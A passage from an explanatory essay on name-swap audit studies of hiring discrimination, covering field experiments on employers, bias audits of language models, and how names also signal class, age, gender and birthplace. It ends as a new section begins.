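# Race, Class and Names in Audits of Language Models for Hiring Discrimination

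## How name-swap studies test for discrimination

Language models now read and grade job applications, and researchers test them for racial discrimination with a method that social scientists developed to study human employers. In a correspondence study, researchers send employers fictitious applications that differ only in a signal such as the applicant's name, and compare the replies. A name-swap audit applies the same design to a language model by having it judge one résumé under different names. In both cases the name stands in for race, but readers also infer other things from a name, such as family wealth, foreign birth and age. Researchers have long disputed how much of the gap between names in employers' replies comes from race and how much from these other impressions, and the same dispute applies to audits of language models.

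### The experiment on employers

Name-swap studies help researchers test for discrimination that labour surveys can't isolate. An employer reading an application sees schools, past jobs, gaps between them and much else, while a survey records only a few of these details. If Black workers get fewer jobs than White workers with the same recorded schooling, employers may be discriminating, or they may be reacting to something the survey left out. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, a 2004 paper by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan, reviews ways to address this problem. Researchers had sent matched pairs of trained testers, one from a minority and one White, to apply for the same jobs, but training could not make two people alike in everything an employer might notice. The testers also knew the study's purpose and could unintentionally behave in ways that produced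 the expected result, and the expense kept samples small. With paper applications, researchers can send the same résumé under either name, chosen at random.

Correspondence tests already existed, mostly in Britain, but they have since become the usual way to study racial discrimination. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, the sociologist Gaddis (2017) counted 89 tests since 1970 that signalled race by name, 72 of them from 2010 or later. More than a third took their names from Bertrand and Mullainathan or from one other published list, so the two economists' method is worth knowing.

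Bertrand and Mullainathan started with real résumés that job seekers in Boston and Chicago had posted online for work in sales, administrative support, clerical services and customer services. They removed the names and contact details. To keep the fictitious applicants from resembling the real ones, they used the Boston résumés in Chicago and the Chicago résumés in Boston, and replaced the schools and employers with local ones. They then sorted the résumés into a better and a weaker pool, and widened the difference by adding details such as certificates, computer skills or volunteer work to the better ones.

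Bertrand and Mullainathan used the birth certificates of all babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979 to calculate how much more common each first name was in one racial group than in the other, and picked candidates from the most distinctive names. They then asked 30 people per name, in public places around Chicago, whether its bearer was White, African-American, something else or impossible to tell. They dropped a few names, such as Maurice and Jerome, that are distinctively Black in the birth records but that many respondents did not identify as Black. The final list had nine first names for each combination of race and sex, including Emily, Anne, Greg and Brad among the White-coded names and Lakisha, Ebony, Jamal and Tyrone among the Black-coded names. The surnames were also chosen to signal race, with Walsh and Baker among the White-coded ones and Washington and Jones among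 the Black-coded ones.

Between July 2001 and May 2002, the researchers answered advertisements in the Sunday *Boston Globe* and *Chicago Tribune*. They sent four résumés in response to most advertisements, two from each pool. In each pool's pair, they randomly gave one résumé a Black-coded name and the other a White-coded name. They also randomized postal addresses and layouts. Each group of applicants had its own voicemail number, and the researchers matched every message to the résumé it answered. They counted a telephone or e-mail invitation to an interview as a callback.

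The researchers sent 4,870 résumés to more than 1,300 advertisers, half with White-coded names and half with Black-coded names. Résumés with White-coded names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-coded names. The difference between these rates, here 3.20 percentage points, is called the callback gap. An applicant with a White-coded name had to send about ten résumés to get one callback, while an applicant with a Black-coded name had to send about fifteen. The researchers estimated that a White-coded name raised the callback rate as much as eight more years of experience would.

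The callback gap is an average across employers, so it is weak evidence about any one of them. For 83% of the advertisements, no applicant got a callback. Employers favoured the White-coded applicants in 8.4% of cases and the Black-coded ones in 3.5%. Each employer received only four résumés, too few to distinguish bias from chance.

To measure discrimination at individual firms, researchers have to apply to each one many times. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters applied to 108 companies from the Fortune 500 and their subsidiaries. They aimed for 125 entry-level vacancies per company, each in a different county, and sent up to eight applications to each vacancy, in pairs with one Black-coded and one White-coded name. They left a day or two between pairs so that nobody would notice the pattern. The applicants' first names came from the 2004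 study and a database of speeding tickets in North Carolina. From the database, the researchers took ten names for each race and sex, looking for names for which more than 90% of bearers belonged to one racial group.

The researchers sent 83,643 applications for 11,114 jobs. Within 30 days, the companies contacted 25.1% of applicants with White-coded names and 23.0% of those with Black-coded names. The headline gap of 2.1 percentage points comes from a regression that adjusts for the other details the researchers varied; the raw difference, before rounding, is closer to 2.0. The gap varied widely between companies, and the 20% that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts lost by applicants with Black-coded names.

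The earlier gap of 3.2 percentage points and the later gap of 2.1 are similar in size, but the first is 50% of the callback rate for Black-coded names and the second only 9%. The percentages differ more because the large companies in the later study contacted applicants with Black-coded names at more than three times the earlier rate, and a similar number of points is a much smaller fraction of a higher rate. Comparisons between employers and language models therefore need to use either percentage points or percentages throughout.

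### The same design with a language model

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, stayed close to the original. They took about 6,000 real entry-level job postings, chosen to resemble the mix of firms in the 2022 experiment, and built four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their first names and surnames, which came from the lists used in the two field experiments. The researchers told the model that it was a hiring manager and must answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should go on to a telephone interview. A program sent the posting and the profile once under each name and recorded the answer. Fourteen models each judged 24,024 pairs.

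The arithmetic is that of a callback gap, with one simplification. A pair in which both applicants get the same answer adds nothing to the difference. If the White-coded applicant alone gets a "yes" in *b* pairs and the Black-coded applicant alone in *c* pairs, the gap is (*b* − *c*) divided by the number of pairs. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443, which gives 2.12 points in favour of White-coded names; none of the newer models significantly favoured them. (The paper puts the gap among human employers in the 2022 experiment at 1.6 points. The published article has 2.1, and that is the figure to set beside a model's.)

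A yes-or-no answer hides small shifts, since a model can rate one applicant slightly lower and still accept both. Many audits ask for a score instead. In *Computer says 'no'*, Lippens (2023) had ChatGPT rate from 1 to 100 how likely it was to invite a candidate. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), a public test set for such audits, collects both a decision and a score, because scores may differ between names even when decisions do not.

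Ranking several candidates at once looks more like a recruiter's real task, but ties can make the results hard to interpret. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five models four copies of the same profile in a single request, each under a different name, and allowed ties. The models tied all four every time. When asked afterwards, in an open question, what the request had been for, they called it a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. They also tied every set in which the profiles differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't establish whether the models are fair or have a hidden preference. For their estimates, Vohra and Ravikiran used sets in which the candidates also differed in quality, and rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at every quality level and list position.

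Name-swap studies are easier to run on a model that sees one candidate at a time than on employers. Lippens gave ChatGPT 1,920 vacancies with 18 applicants each, 34,560 combinations in all, and the run took about eight hours. Because the model kept no memory between requests, the same résumé could be submitted under different names without arousing suspicion or affecting the next judgement. This lets researchers compare a model's judgements of the same résumé under each name. A human recruiter would notice the repetition, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send each employer different résumés and could compare Black-coded and White-coded names only on average, across many employers.

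Researchers can also repeat an identical request, including the name, to measure how much a model's answers vary when nothing has changed. This variation is called the noise floor. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), an audit of how models judge startup founders, ran each of 216 combinations of name, education and university 25 times. Some auditors skip this step because they set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. Gao and colleagues treat the answers as fixed at that setting, but Vohra and Ravikiran warn that they are not, so repeating at least some of the requests seems safer.

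Even then, researchers need to use the noise floor carefully. Morla and colleagues admit that they misused it in an earlier draft of their paper. They divided the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups of names by the difference between two identical runs, and interpreted the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity. But the spread among six random draws is larger on average than the difference between two, so normally distributed noise alone would produce an expected ratio of about 2.25.

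A model's answer is not equivalent to an employer's decision. Bertrand and Mullainathan called even the callback a crude measure, because it does not measure whether applicants are hired or what they are paid. A model's "yes" to a researcher's prompt is further removed from both outcomes.

### What a random name leaves open

A name can convey more than race, whether a study tests employers or language models. Bertrand and Mullainathan wrote of racial differences for convenience, but noted that their results were strictly "about the racial soundingness of names". They considered other ways to signal race, such as membership of a minority organisation, but thought these would probably convey even more information besides race.

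A name-signal confound is anything other than race that differs between the groups of names and could itself affect the decision. Critics most often raise perceived class, which is the education, income or social standing that a reader infers from a name. This inference may not match the actual circumstances of people with that name, so researchers measure it by surveying people. In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) asked Americans what education and income, or what social class, they would expect a person with a given name to have. On average, respondents ranked Black-coded names below White-coded ones on these measures.

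An invented employer shows why this matters. Suppose she pays no attention to race, but calls back 10% of the applicants she takes for middle-class and 5% of those she takes for working-class. Suppose also that she reads 90% of White-coded names as middle-class and only 30% of Black-coded names. She will then call back 9.5% of the applicants with White-coded names (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5) and 6.5% of those with Black-coded names (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5). That is a gap of three points, close to what Bertrand and Mullainathan found. An employer who cared only about race could produce the same two percentages. Lakisha loses interviews either way, but the cause is different, and the callback rates alone cannot tell the two employers apart. (Bertrand and Mullainathan looked for signs that class was behind their gap and found little evidence of it.)

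Random assignment cannot separate the effects of race and class when a name suggests both. It breaks the link between the name and the rest of the résumé. Applicants called Lakisha and applicants called Emily have, on average, the same schools, jobs and addresses, so the name must have caused the difference in callbacks. But readers get an impression of both race and class from the name, so reassigning names among résumés cannot show how much each contributed. Larger samples only make the estimate of the combined effect more precise. This applies both to 4,870 résumés sent to employers and to 24,024 pairs put to a language model. Morla and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe any disparity in their benchmark as a response to "the whole bundle a name carries".

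Reading a gap between names as the effect of race alone requires the exclusion restriction, which is the assumption that a name affects the decision only through the race it signals. A related condition, information equivalence, is that changing the signalled race leaves the reader's other beliefs about the applicant unchanged. The exclusion restriction can hold even when information equivalence fails. For example, a recruiter may suppose that Jamal comes from a poorer family than Greg but give this no weight, so the gap still reflects race. Class distorts the result only if the names differ in perceived class and the reader acts on that difference.

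The class impression a name gives can make the measured racial gap larger or smaller than the effect of race alone. If an employer marks down both Black applicants and applicants who seem poor, the gap overstates the effect of race. If a language model favours Black applicants but marks down those who seem poor, the two effects partly cancel, and an audit may find little or no gap even though the model responds to both race and class.

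## What names signal to people besides race

Birth records show who receives a name, while surveys show what readers infer from it, and the two can differ. Gaddis found that 80% of children named Jamal in New York state had Black mothers, but more than 95% of survey respondents associated the name with Black people when he showed it with a Black-coded surname. Employers don't look up birth records, so only what they infer from a name can affect a callback. Yet fewer than one in five of the 89 tests that Gaddis counted had checked how people read the names.

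### Who bears the names

In *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names*, Fryer and Levitt (2004) traced these names through California birth records. In the 1960s, Black and White parents chose fairly similar first names. In the early 1970s, most Black parents, especially in segregated neighbourhoods, turned to more distinctive names, while a smaller group moved towards names common among White families. Fryer and Levitt thought the rise of the Black Power movement best explained the change. At first, a distinctively Black name was a weak sign of a family's means. It became a much stronger one among children born in the 1980s and 1990s, when parents who chose such names tended to live in poorer areas and have less schooling.

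Bertrand and Mullainathan used names given to babies born between 1974 and 1979, after the new names had spread but before they had become a strong sign of family income in California. The employers who read those names in 2001 may also have pictured younger people, so their impressions need not match the families who chose the names in the 1970s.

Most Black parents choose names that are also common among White parents. Between 1994 and 2012, Black mothers in New York State gave only 15 names to more than 3,000 children each, and most of these, such as Anthony, Ashley and Joshua, were also popular with White mothers. Isaiah was the only one of the 15 that more Black mothers than White mothers chose. Gaddis calculated that 18.9% of Black children born in the state in those years had a name more common among Black mothers than White mothers. A study that signals race by first name therefore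 tests how employers treat a minority of Black applicants, and provides little evidence about those with names like Joshua.

Names that are equally distinctive by race can be chosen by mothers with very different levels of education. DaQuan and Jabari are the clearest pair in the New York records. Of the children named DaQuan, 91.8% had Black mothers, as did 92.1% of those named Jabari, so a researcher who looked only at race would treat the names as interchangeable. But only 12.8% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 56.8% of those who chose Jabari.

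The state reports mothers' race and education in separate tables, so these education figures include the roughly 8% of mothers who were not Black. They are too few to explain the difference between Jabari and DaQuan. Even if every non-Black mother of a Jabari had been to college and no non-Black mother of a DaQuan had, the share of Black mothers who had been to college would still be about 53% for Jabari and 14% for DaQuan.

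### Which names readers recognise as Black

To find out how people read such names, Gaddis ran a survey experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Between September 2014 and August 2015, 7,881 people completed it. Gaddis chose 200 first names: 80 given mostly by Black mothers, 80 given mostly by White mothers and 40 Hispanic names. Two of the 80 Black-coded names, Jasmine and Kiara, were not given mostly by Black mothers, but he included them because they appear on published lists of Black names. Each respondent saw 20 of the names and typed the race or ethnicity they associated with each, or "none". About 30% of respondents saw only first names, and the rest also saw surnames that Gaddis had picked from census data.

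Respondents associated the Black-coded first names with Black people 75.0% of the time when they saw no surname. A Black-coded surname raised the figure to 82.5%, and a White-coded one lowered it to 66.5%. With a Black-coded surname, the rate was above 95% for DaShawn, Tanisha, Tremayne, Jamal and DaQuan, but below 65% for Bria, Sade, Kaylah, Lyric and Jasmine. When first names had matching surnames, respondents associated 67 of the 80 White-coded names with the intended race more than 90% of the time, compared with 30 of the 80 Black-coded names.

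Much of the variation followed the education of the mothers who typically choose each name. Gaddis ranked the names within each race by the share of mothers with at least some college education. The table gives the share of answers that matched the intended race. It pools all the surname conditions, some of which put a Hispanic surname after a White-coded first name, so figures should be compared within columns, not across them.

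| Education of mothers who gave the name | Black-coded names read as Black | White-coded names read as White |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of names | 91.8% | 64.0% |
| Middle half | 76.8% | 73.2% |
| Highest quarter | 59.5% | 75.7% |

Respondents were less likely to recognise names as Black when the Black mothers who chose them were more educated. This could be because more White people have those names, so Gaddis used a regression to hold constant the share of mothers choosing each name who were Black, as well as the name's popularity, its gender and the type of surname. Compared with names in the middle half by mothers' education, the odds of recognition were 2.84 times as high for the lowest quarter and 0.43 times as high for the highest. Given the middle group's recognition rate of 76.8%, these odds ratios imply rates of about 90% and 59%, almost the same as the raw figures. Respondents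 were apparently using something about the names other than how many Black people have them.

People may treat signs of low status as signs of being Black. Barlow and Lahey (2018), in *What Race Is Lacey?*, asked student volunteers to judge the race and social standing of first names. The students were four times as likely to call a White name Black when they thought the mother was uneducated as when they thought she was highly educated. Most still judged race correctly, and students are a narrow sample. But the result fits the pattern in Gaddis's table, including the lower scores of White-coded names from less educated mothers.

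This makes it hard to separate race from class. A researcher looking for Black-coded names that don't suggest poverty could use names such as Nia or Malcolm, which educated Black mothers choose more often, but readers are less likely to recognise them as Black. Names that convey race clearly, such as DaQuan, tend to come from less educated families.

A weaker racial signal can also look like an effect of class. Suppose employers ignore class, never mistake a White-coded name for a Black one, and call back applicants they take to be Black four percentage points less often than everyone else. If they recognise names at the rates in the table, the callback gap will be 3.7 points for Black-coded names from the least educated mothers (0.918 × 4) and 2.4 points for those from the most educated (0.595 × 4). A researcher who saw the gap shrink by a third might conclude that employers were reacting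 to class, when these employers had just failed to recognise some of the applicants as Black.

Surnames offer limited help in signalling race, because only nine of the 1,000 most common American surnames belong mostly to Black people. Washington is the strongest signal, with 89.9% of its bearers Black, compared with only 53.0% for Jackson. A Black-coded surname is also not enough on its own. When Gaddis paired Black-coded surnames with White-coded first names, respondents still read the names as White 67.9% of the time. He mentions three audits of the value of for-profit college degrees, from about the same period, that reached different conclusions about racial discrimination. The one that found no discrimination had combined generic or White-coded first names with Black-coded surnames, so many employers could have missed the signal. The audits differed in other ways too, so the names may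 not explain the disagreement.

Recognition also depends on the reader. Black respondents recognised 79.6% of the Black-coded names, White respondents 75.1% and Asian respondents 67.7%. The respondents were Mechanical Turk workers, who are younger, more educated and more liberal than Americans in general, and Gaddis did not select them for involvement in hiring. He also asked them to think about race, which a recruiter skimming a résumé might not do. His rates are therefore better for comparing how clearly names signal race than for estimating how often employers would notice the signal.

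### What readers infer about class

*Signaling Class* (Gaddis, 2023) combined birth records with the answers of 7,695 respondents, who judged the social class of 636 full names. The social background of the people who have a name had a large effect on how respondents judged Black-coded names, but only a small effect for White-coded ones. So the choice between DaQuan and Jabari probably changes the impression of class much more than the choice between two White-coded names.

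Crabtree and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on how perceived class differs between racial groups. They pooled five surveys in which 11,530 respondents judged 1,000 full names. For the first three surveys, they took the ten most common distinctive first names and the ten most common distinctive surnames for each of four groups, and made every possible pairing within each group, for a total of 400 names. Respondents guessed each person's education, from high school to a doctorate, and placed their income in one of three bands. They rated Asian-coded names slightly above White-coded names on education and about the same on income. They rated Black-coded names lower on both measures, and Hispanic-coded names lowest.

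The fourth survey covered the other 600 names and asked directly about social class. On average, respondents placed White-coded names between middle and upper class, and Black-coded names between middle class and lower or working class. Hispanic-coded names ranked slightly below Black-coded names. Ratings varied widely within each group, and a few Black-coded names ranked above middle class while a few White-coded names ranked below it, but most White-coded names ranked above most Black-coded ones. Researchers could therefore match names from the two groups on perceived class, but they would have to use the higher-ranked Black-coded names and the lower-ranked White-coded names. Based on Gaddis's results, those Black-coded names might be harder to recognise as Black.

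The wording of the questions probably made these impressions look firmer than they are. In the first three surveys, respondents had to choose an education level and an income band for every name, with no option to say they couldn't tell. They also answered a question about race first, which may have prompted them to think of racial averages. The fourth survey avoided both problems by asking only about class and letting people type "none", and it produced a similar ranking. Crabtree and colleagues then dropped the answers that were blank or "none", 9.7% of the total, so the averages cover only people who associated the name with a class. Even the respondents who typed "none" had been prompted to consider class, which a hiring manager may never do when reading a name.

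A résumé also contains better evidence of class than a name, such as where the applicant went to college, and this might override a reader's first impression. Crabtree and colleagues tested this in their fifth survey. Each of 1,858 respondents read a sentence giving a person's name and one of three qualifications: a high school diploma, a state university degree, or a degree from an Ivy League university. They then classified the person as lower or working class, middle class, or upper class. When the qualification was a high school diploma or a state university degree, respondents rated people with Black-coded names lower in class than people with White-coded names and the same education. The gap was considerably smaller for people with Ivy League degrees, but still statistically significant.

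The results of that survey show that people can perceive two applicants as differing in class even when their stated education is the same. This matters for correspondence studies, which usually match applicants on schooling. But the class gap between two otherwise identical résumés could be smaller than the one in this survey, because a résumé with several jobs, an address and a list of skills gives readers far more information than a one-sentence description. The results also can't show how much the gap narrows when a reader who has seen only a name learns that the applicant has an ordinary degree, because every respondent saw some qualification.

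*What Age Is in a Name?* (Johfre 2020) found much weaker class signals. The study, again on Mechanical Turk, had 830 people rate 228 first names and measured class by the education of the named person's parents. The highest-ranked names, including Hannah and Meredith, differed only moderately from the lowest, such as Tremayne and Precious. Johfre suggests that the difference from earlier research may be due to the measure or the choice of names, which were not selected to vary in class. Respondents also saw no surnames.

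The direction was the same, however. The more a name seemed White rather than Black, the higher respondents rated the chance that the parents had been to college (the correlation was 0.67 in magnitude). The two ratings moved together quite regularly from name to name, even though the differences in perceived education were modest. The evidence that a class difference exists between Black-coded and White-coded names is therefore stronger than the evidence for how large it is, which depends on what researchers ask.

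The effect of a minority name on perceived status varies by country. LMU Munich's *Beware of names* (2026) describes a survey in which Alisia Bauer and Anna Zamberlan asked 900 people in Italy, Germany and the United States to rate combinations of first names and surnames. Respondents in Italy and the United States gave significantly lower status to names they associated with ethnic minorities, but respondents in Germany did not. American findings about perceived class may therefore be a poor guide to name-swap studies in other countries.

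### Age, gender and birthplace

Groups of names can also differ in the impressions they give of traits other than class. Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, collected ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics. Impressions of age matter in hiring because employers may discriminate by age as well as by race.

Johfre asked respondents to imagine an average person with each name and estimate that person's age. The average estimates ranged from 16 for Cayden to 66 for Deloris. Names that seemed older also tended to seem White. Of the 228 names, only Leroy clearly suggested both a Black person and someone over 40, although Johfre included 21 names that were distinctively common among Black men born between 1900 and 1920. This may be partly because distinctively Black names became much more common only in the last third of the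 twentieth century. Johfre also took many of the Black-coded names from Gaddis's list, which relied on births from 1994 onwards and may have favoured younger names.

The 36 first names in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment show the same difference. In Johfre's published ratings, the White-coded names have an average perceived age of about 38, and the Black-coded names about 32. Emily and Lakisha both seemed to be 31 or 32, but Anne seemed to be 51. Leroy was the only Black-coded name that seemed older than 36. The perceived ages differed even though all 36 names were drawn from births in the same six years.

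It's hard to say whether the age difference suggested by the names made the callback gap larger or smaller. An employer who wanted experience might have preferred applicants who seemed older, while one who wanted a junior assistant might have preferred younger ones. The résumés also listed each applicant's work history, which indicated age much better than a first name did. Age signals from names could matter more in a study that shows readers only a name and a few details.

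Researchers can't reliably predict perceived age from birth records. Johfre compared the ratings with the average birth year of everyone given each name, and the two often differed by decades. Respondents thought that people with long-popular names, such as Anna and Catherine, were younger than the records implied. Some of this difference may arise because the records include people who have died, while respondents were presumably picturing someone alive. An employer also pictures a living applicant, so the average birth year is the wrong figure for researchers to match.

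In all three countries that Bauer and Zamberlan studied, respondents also gave higher status to names they associated with older people. If Black-coded names suggest younger applicants in the United States, that may partly explain why people see those names as lower class. Johfre's data give little support to this idea, because the link between a name's perceived age and its perceived parental education disappeared after controlling for perceived race. But parental education should depend less on a person's age than their own income or occupation does.

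Differences in perceived gender matter more when a study compares Chinese or Indian names with other names than when it compares Black-coded and White-coded names. Goh's *Are Brenda, Juanita, and Latoya More Feminine Than Jia and Neha?* compared names from five groups in three studies with 1,100 American participants. Participants rated Chinese and Indian women's names as less feminine than Black, Hispanic and White women's names, and Chinese and Indian men's names as less masculine than the other men's names. They were also less certain which gender the Chinese and Indian names belonged to. An employer may therefore be less sure that Jia is a woman than that Emily is, in which case a study meant to vary only race would also vary how clearly the names convey gender.

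The same is true of birthplace, for which researchers have used perceived citizenship as a rough substitute. *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023) presents the data from the first three class surveys, which also asked whether a person with each name would be a US citizen. Respondents were about 20 percentage points less likely to say yes for Hispanic-coded names than for White-coded ones. They were more likely to say yes for the 200 names that paired an English first name with an Asian surname than for names in which both parts were Asian.

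Citizenship and birthplace are different, since many immigrants become citizens. But an employer who doubts that an applicant is a citizen may also wonder about their English or their right to work, and could reject them for either reason without having a preference about ethnicity. A researcher can reduce that doubt by giving an Asian-coded applicant an English first name, but the applicant then represents only Asian Americans who use such names.

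## Whether perceived class explains the callback gap

Americans on average place people with Black-coded names lower in class than people with White-coded names, but this distorts a correspondence study only if employers act on the impression. Researchers can test this by comparing names within a racial group. If perceived class influences callbacks, a Black-coded name that suggests a comfortable family should get more callbacks than one that suggests a poor family. Researchers have also tried different sets of names and asked people what they believe about each applicant to see whether the racial gap shrinks.

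### The first checks

Bertrand and Mullainathan had assigned addresses at random, so they could first use their own data to test whether a good neighbourhood made up for a Black-coded name. Callbacks rose by about half a percentage point for every ten-point increase in the share of college-educated residents in the applicant's zip code. A better address helped applicants about equally whichever kind of name they had. If employers were marking down applicants with names like Lakisha because they assumed those applicants were poor, an address in an educated area should have narrowed the gap.

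This comparison is too imprecise to settle much. The published estimates imply that the callback gap differs by less than a tenth of a point between a neighbourhood one standard deviation above average in its share of college-educated residents and one a standard deviation below. But the 95% margin is about three points either way, and the overall gap was only 3.2 points, so the data can't rule out that an address in the more educated neighbourhood removed nearly all of it.

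An address also can't correct an employer's impression if the employer stops reading before reaching it. Leavitt and Rivera-Burgos (2024) examine this problem in email experiments in *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry*. Recipients see the sender's name before deciding whether to open the email, but see any further information only after opening it. Someone who would open Emily's email but not Lakisha's never learns anything more about Lakisha, so the missing reply could be due to her race or to what the recipient assumed about her because of her race. The extra information can distinguish between these explanations only among recipients who would open both emails.

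The problem should be milder with résumés, which show the name and address together. Still, employers may have read the résumés with Black-coded names less closely. A better résumé raised the callback rate by 2.3 percentage points for White-coded names and by only 0.5 points for Black-coded names, although the difference between these gains could be due to chance.

Bertrand and Mullainathan also reasoned that employers who cared about social background would care most in jobs that involved dealing with people. The gap was no larger for advertisements that asked for communication skills, but only 12% of advertisements asked for them, and the margin of error is again close to three points.

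In their best-known check, they used Massachusetts birth records from 1970 to 1986 to find, for each first name, the share of mothers within the relevant racial group who had at least finished high school. They then ranked the names in each group by this share and by callback rate, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

| Group of names | Mothers who finished high school: names in the experiment | Mothers who finished high school: all babies in the group | Rank correlation with callbacks |
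|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 91.7% | 83.9% | −0.32 |
| White men | 91.7% | 83.5% | −0.03 |
| Black women | 61.0% | 70.2% | −0.38 |
| Black men | 66.7% | 68.9% | −0.60 |

The gap in mothers' education between the Black and White names in the experiment was larger than the gap between Black and White babies in general, which gives some support to the class explanation. But if employers were reacting to class, names with better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks within each group. The correlation between mothers' education and callbacks was negative in all four groups, though none of the correlations was statistically significant.

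Among the women's names, the share of mothers who had finished high school differed by about 31 percentage points between the two racial groups. If this difference in class background explained the whole callback gap, each ten-point increase in that share would add about one callback per hundred applications. Aisha, at 77.2%, should then have received nearly five more callbacks per hundred applications than Latonya, at 31.3%. Employers actually called back 2.2% of the applications under the name Aisha and 9.1% of those under Latonya.

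A straight line fitted through all nine Black women's names also slopes the wrong way, and the 95% range for its slope excludes the value needed for class to explain the callback gap. That exclusion depends on Latonya, whose education figure is partly a guess because the state did not release exact counts below ten births and Bertrand and Mullainathan filled in five for those counts. Without Latonya, the range is wide enough to include the needed value.

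The small number of names is a more general weakness. With nine names in a group, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant. The callback rates are also unreliable, since each woman's name appeared on about 200 résumés and each man's on about 70. If employers' true callback rate for a man's name were 6%, a sample of 70 could easily show anything from almost 0% to nearly 12%. Simonsohn objected to the checks on these grounds in *How to Study Discrimination (or Anything) With Names; If You Must* (2015), calling the measures of class "extremely noisy" and the samples small. He thought researchers should choose names that avoid the problem instead of looking for signs of it afterwards. Mullainathan replied that it wasn't clear studies of race should control for status at all, since the two are correlated in real life.

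Some names may also have signaled religion, which could have hidden an effect of class. Aisha, Rasheed, Kareem, Hakim and Jamal are names of Arabic origin, and the mothers of children with each of these names had more education than the average for the name's group. Aisha had the lowest callback rate among the Black women's names, and Rasheed had the lowest among the Black men's names. The experiment continued for months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when some employers may have avoided applicants they took to be Muslim. This is a conjecture, but with so few names, one such reaction could reverse a correlation between mothers' education and callbacks.

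Birth records also describe the people who have a name, but employers see only the name. Crabtree and colleagues argue that Americans have mistaken ideas about economic conditions, so demographic records are a poor substitute for asking people what they perceive. The objection has some merit, but it may matter less for Black-coded names, because Gaddis's 2023 survey found that the actual background of people with those names strongly affected how respondents judged the names.

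The check was also biased towards finding a class effect. Gaddis found that readers are less likely to recognise Black-coded names as Black if educated mothers tend to choose them, so discrimination purely by race could have looked like a preference for higher-class names. Bertrand and Mullainathan saw no such pattern, which makes their result better evidence against a large class effect than the small number of names might suggest, though it can't rule out a moderate one.

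### Tests on legislators

Two experiments on American state legislators improve on the name-by-name check in different ways, and their results conflict. Answering constituents' emails is different from hiring, but legislators also have reasons to care about class, since richer people are more likely to donate and vote.

In *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names*, Butler and Homola (2017) reanalysed a 2010 experiment in which legislators were sent 6,951 emails requesting information, under 123 different names: 46 White-coded, 35 Black-coded and 42 Latino. White legislators had answered White-coded names more often than the others. To see whether class or politics could explain this, Butler and Homola obtained records of almost 9.3 million people with the same first names from a commercial voter database. They combined income, education, housing and turnout into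 a single "political resources" score for each name, and also measured party membership.

Within each racial group, Butler and Homola correlated the names' reply rates with the resources score and with measures of party membership. None of the 15 correlations was statistically significant. Their average size was about 0.1, so a typical measure accounted for about 1% of the variation in reply rates. Race had a correlation of 0.33 with reply rates and accounted for about 11% of the variation. In regressions on the individual emails, adding the resources score and the probability that the sender shared the legislator's party barely changed the estimated penalties for Black-coded and Latino names.

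With 35 to 46 names per group, a correlation has to reach about 0.3 to be significant, compared with 0.7 for nine names. A class effect would still have been hard to detect because each name appeared on only 51 to 66 emails. If legislators answered about half of them, chance could move a name's reply rate by more than ten points in either direction. This noise weakens every correlation, including the one with race. The regressions avoid some of this problem by using each email separately, but they share another weakness with the 2004 check, because the scores describe people who have the names, not what legislators thought of them.

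Landgrave and Weller (2021), in *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?*, asked 446 Mechanical Turk workers what race, class, gender and migration status 12 men's names suggested, with about 65 people rating each name. The share who thought a name suggested a working-class person ranged from 12% for Ethan Miller to 45% for Jamal Gaines. Ratings also differed among Black-coded names, with only 20% thinking Tyreke Brown was working-class. In October 2018, Landgrave and Weller emailed 4,460 legislators under these names, posing as a student who needed help registering to vote.

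Names that more people considered working-class received fewer replies. The estimate implies that legislators would answer Jamal Gaines about ten percentage points less often than Ethan Miller because of the difference in perceived class. Black-coded names received slightly fewer replies than White-coded ones, but the difference was not significant and disappeared once the analysis included class and the other perceptions.

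Landgrave and Weller also found a class effect within racial groups. They measured whether legislators explained where to register, counting non-replies as no explanation. With the names' intended race held constant, legislators gave this information less often to names that seemed more working-class. They gave it to Hispanic-coded names 3.3 percentage points less often than to White-coded names, and controlling for perceived class reduced this difference to almost zero.

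This looks like the opposite of Butler and Homola's result, perhaps because the measure of class is better. But 12 names are too few to reliably separate five perceptions that tend to occur together. When Landgrave and Weller put all five into one regression, the penalty for seeming Hispanic roughly doubled, and the estimated effect of seeming to be a migrant changed from clearly negative to positive. Such swings suggest that the data can't reliably divide the effect among the perceptions. The estimate for class stayed about the same size, but its margin of error doubled and it was only just significant. Anything else unusual about Jamal Gaines or Michael Gonzalez, the two names that seemed most working-class, could also look like an effect of class.

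Neither study therefore measures perceived class across enough names, since one judges class from records and the other uses too few names. Landgrave and Weller's finding does show that Butler and Homola's null result is not a general justification for ignoring class.

### Experiments with other Black-coded names

If the Black-coded names in the 2004 experiment lowered callbacks because they suggested poverty, Black-coded names that don't suggest poverty should produce little or no gap. Two experiments on employers seem to fit this prediction, but both have problems with how they signalled or recorded race.

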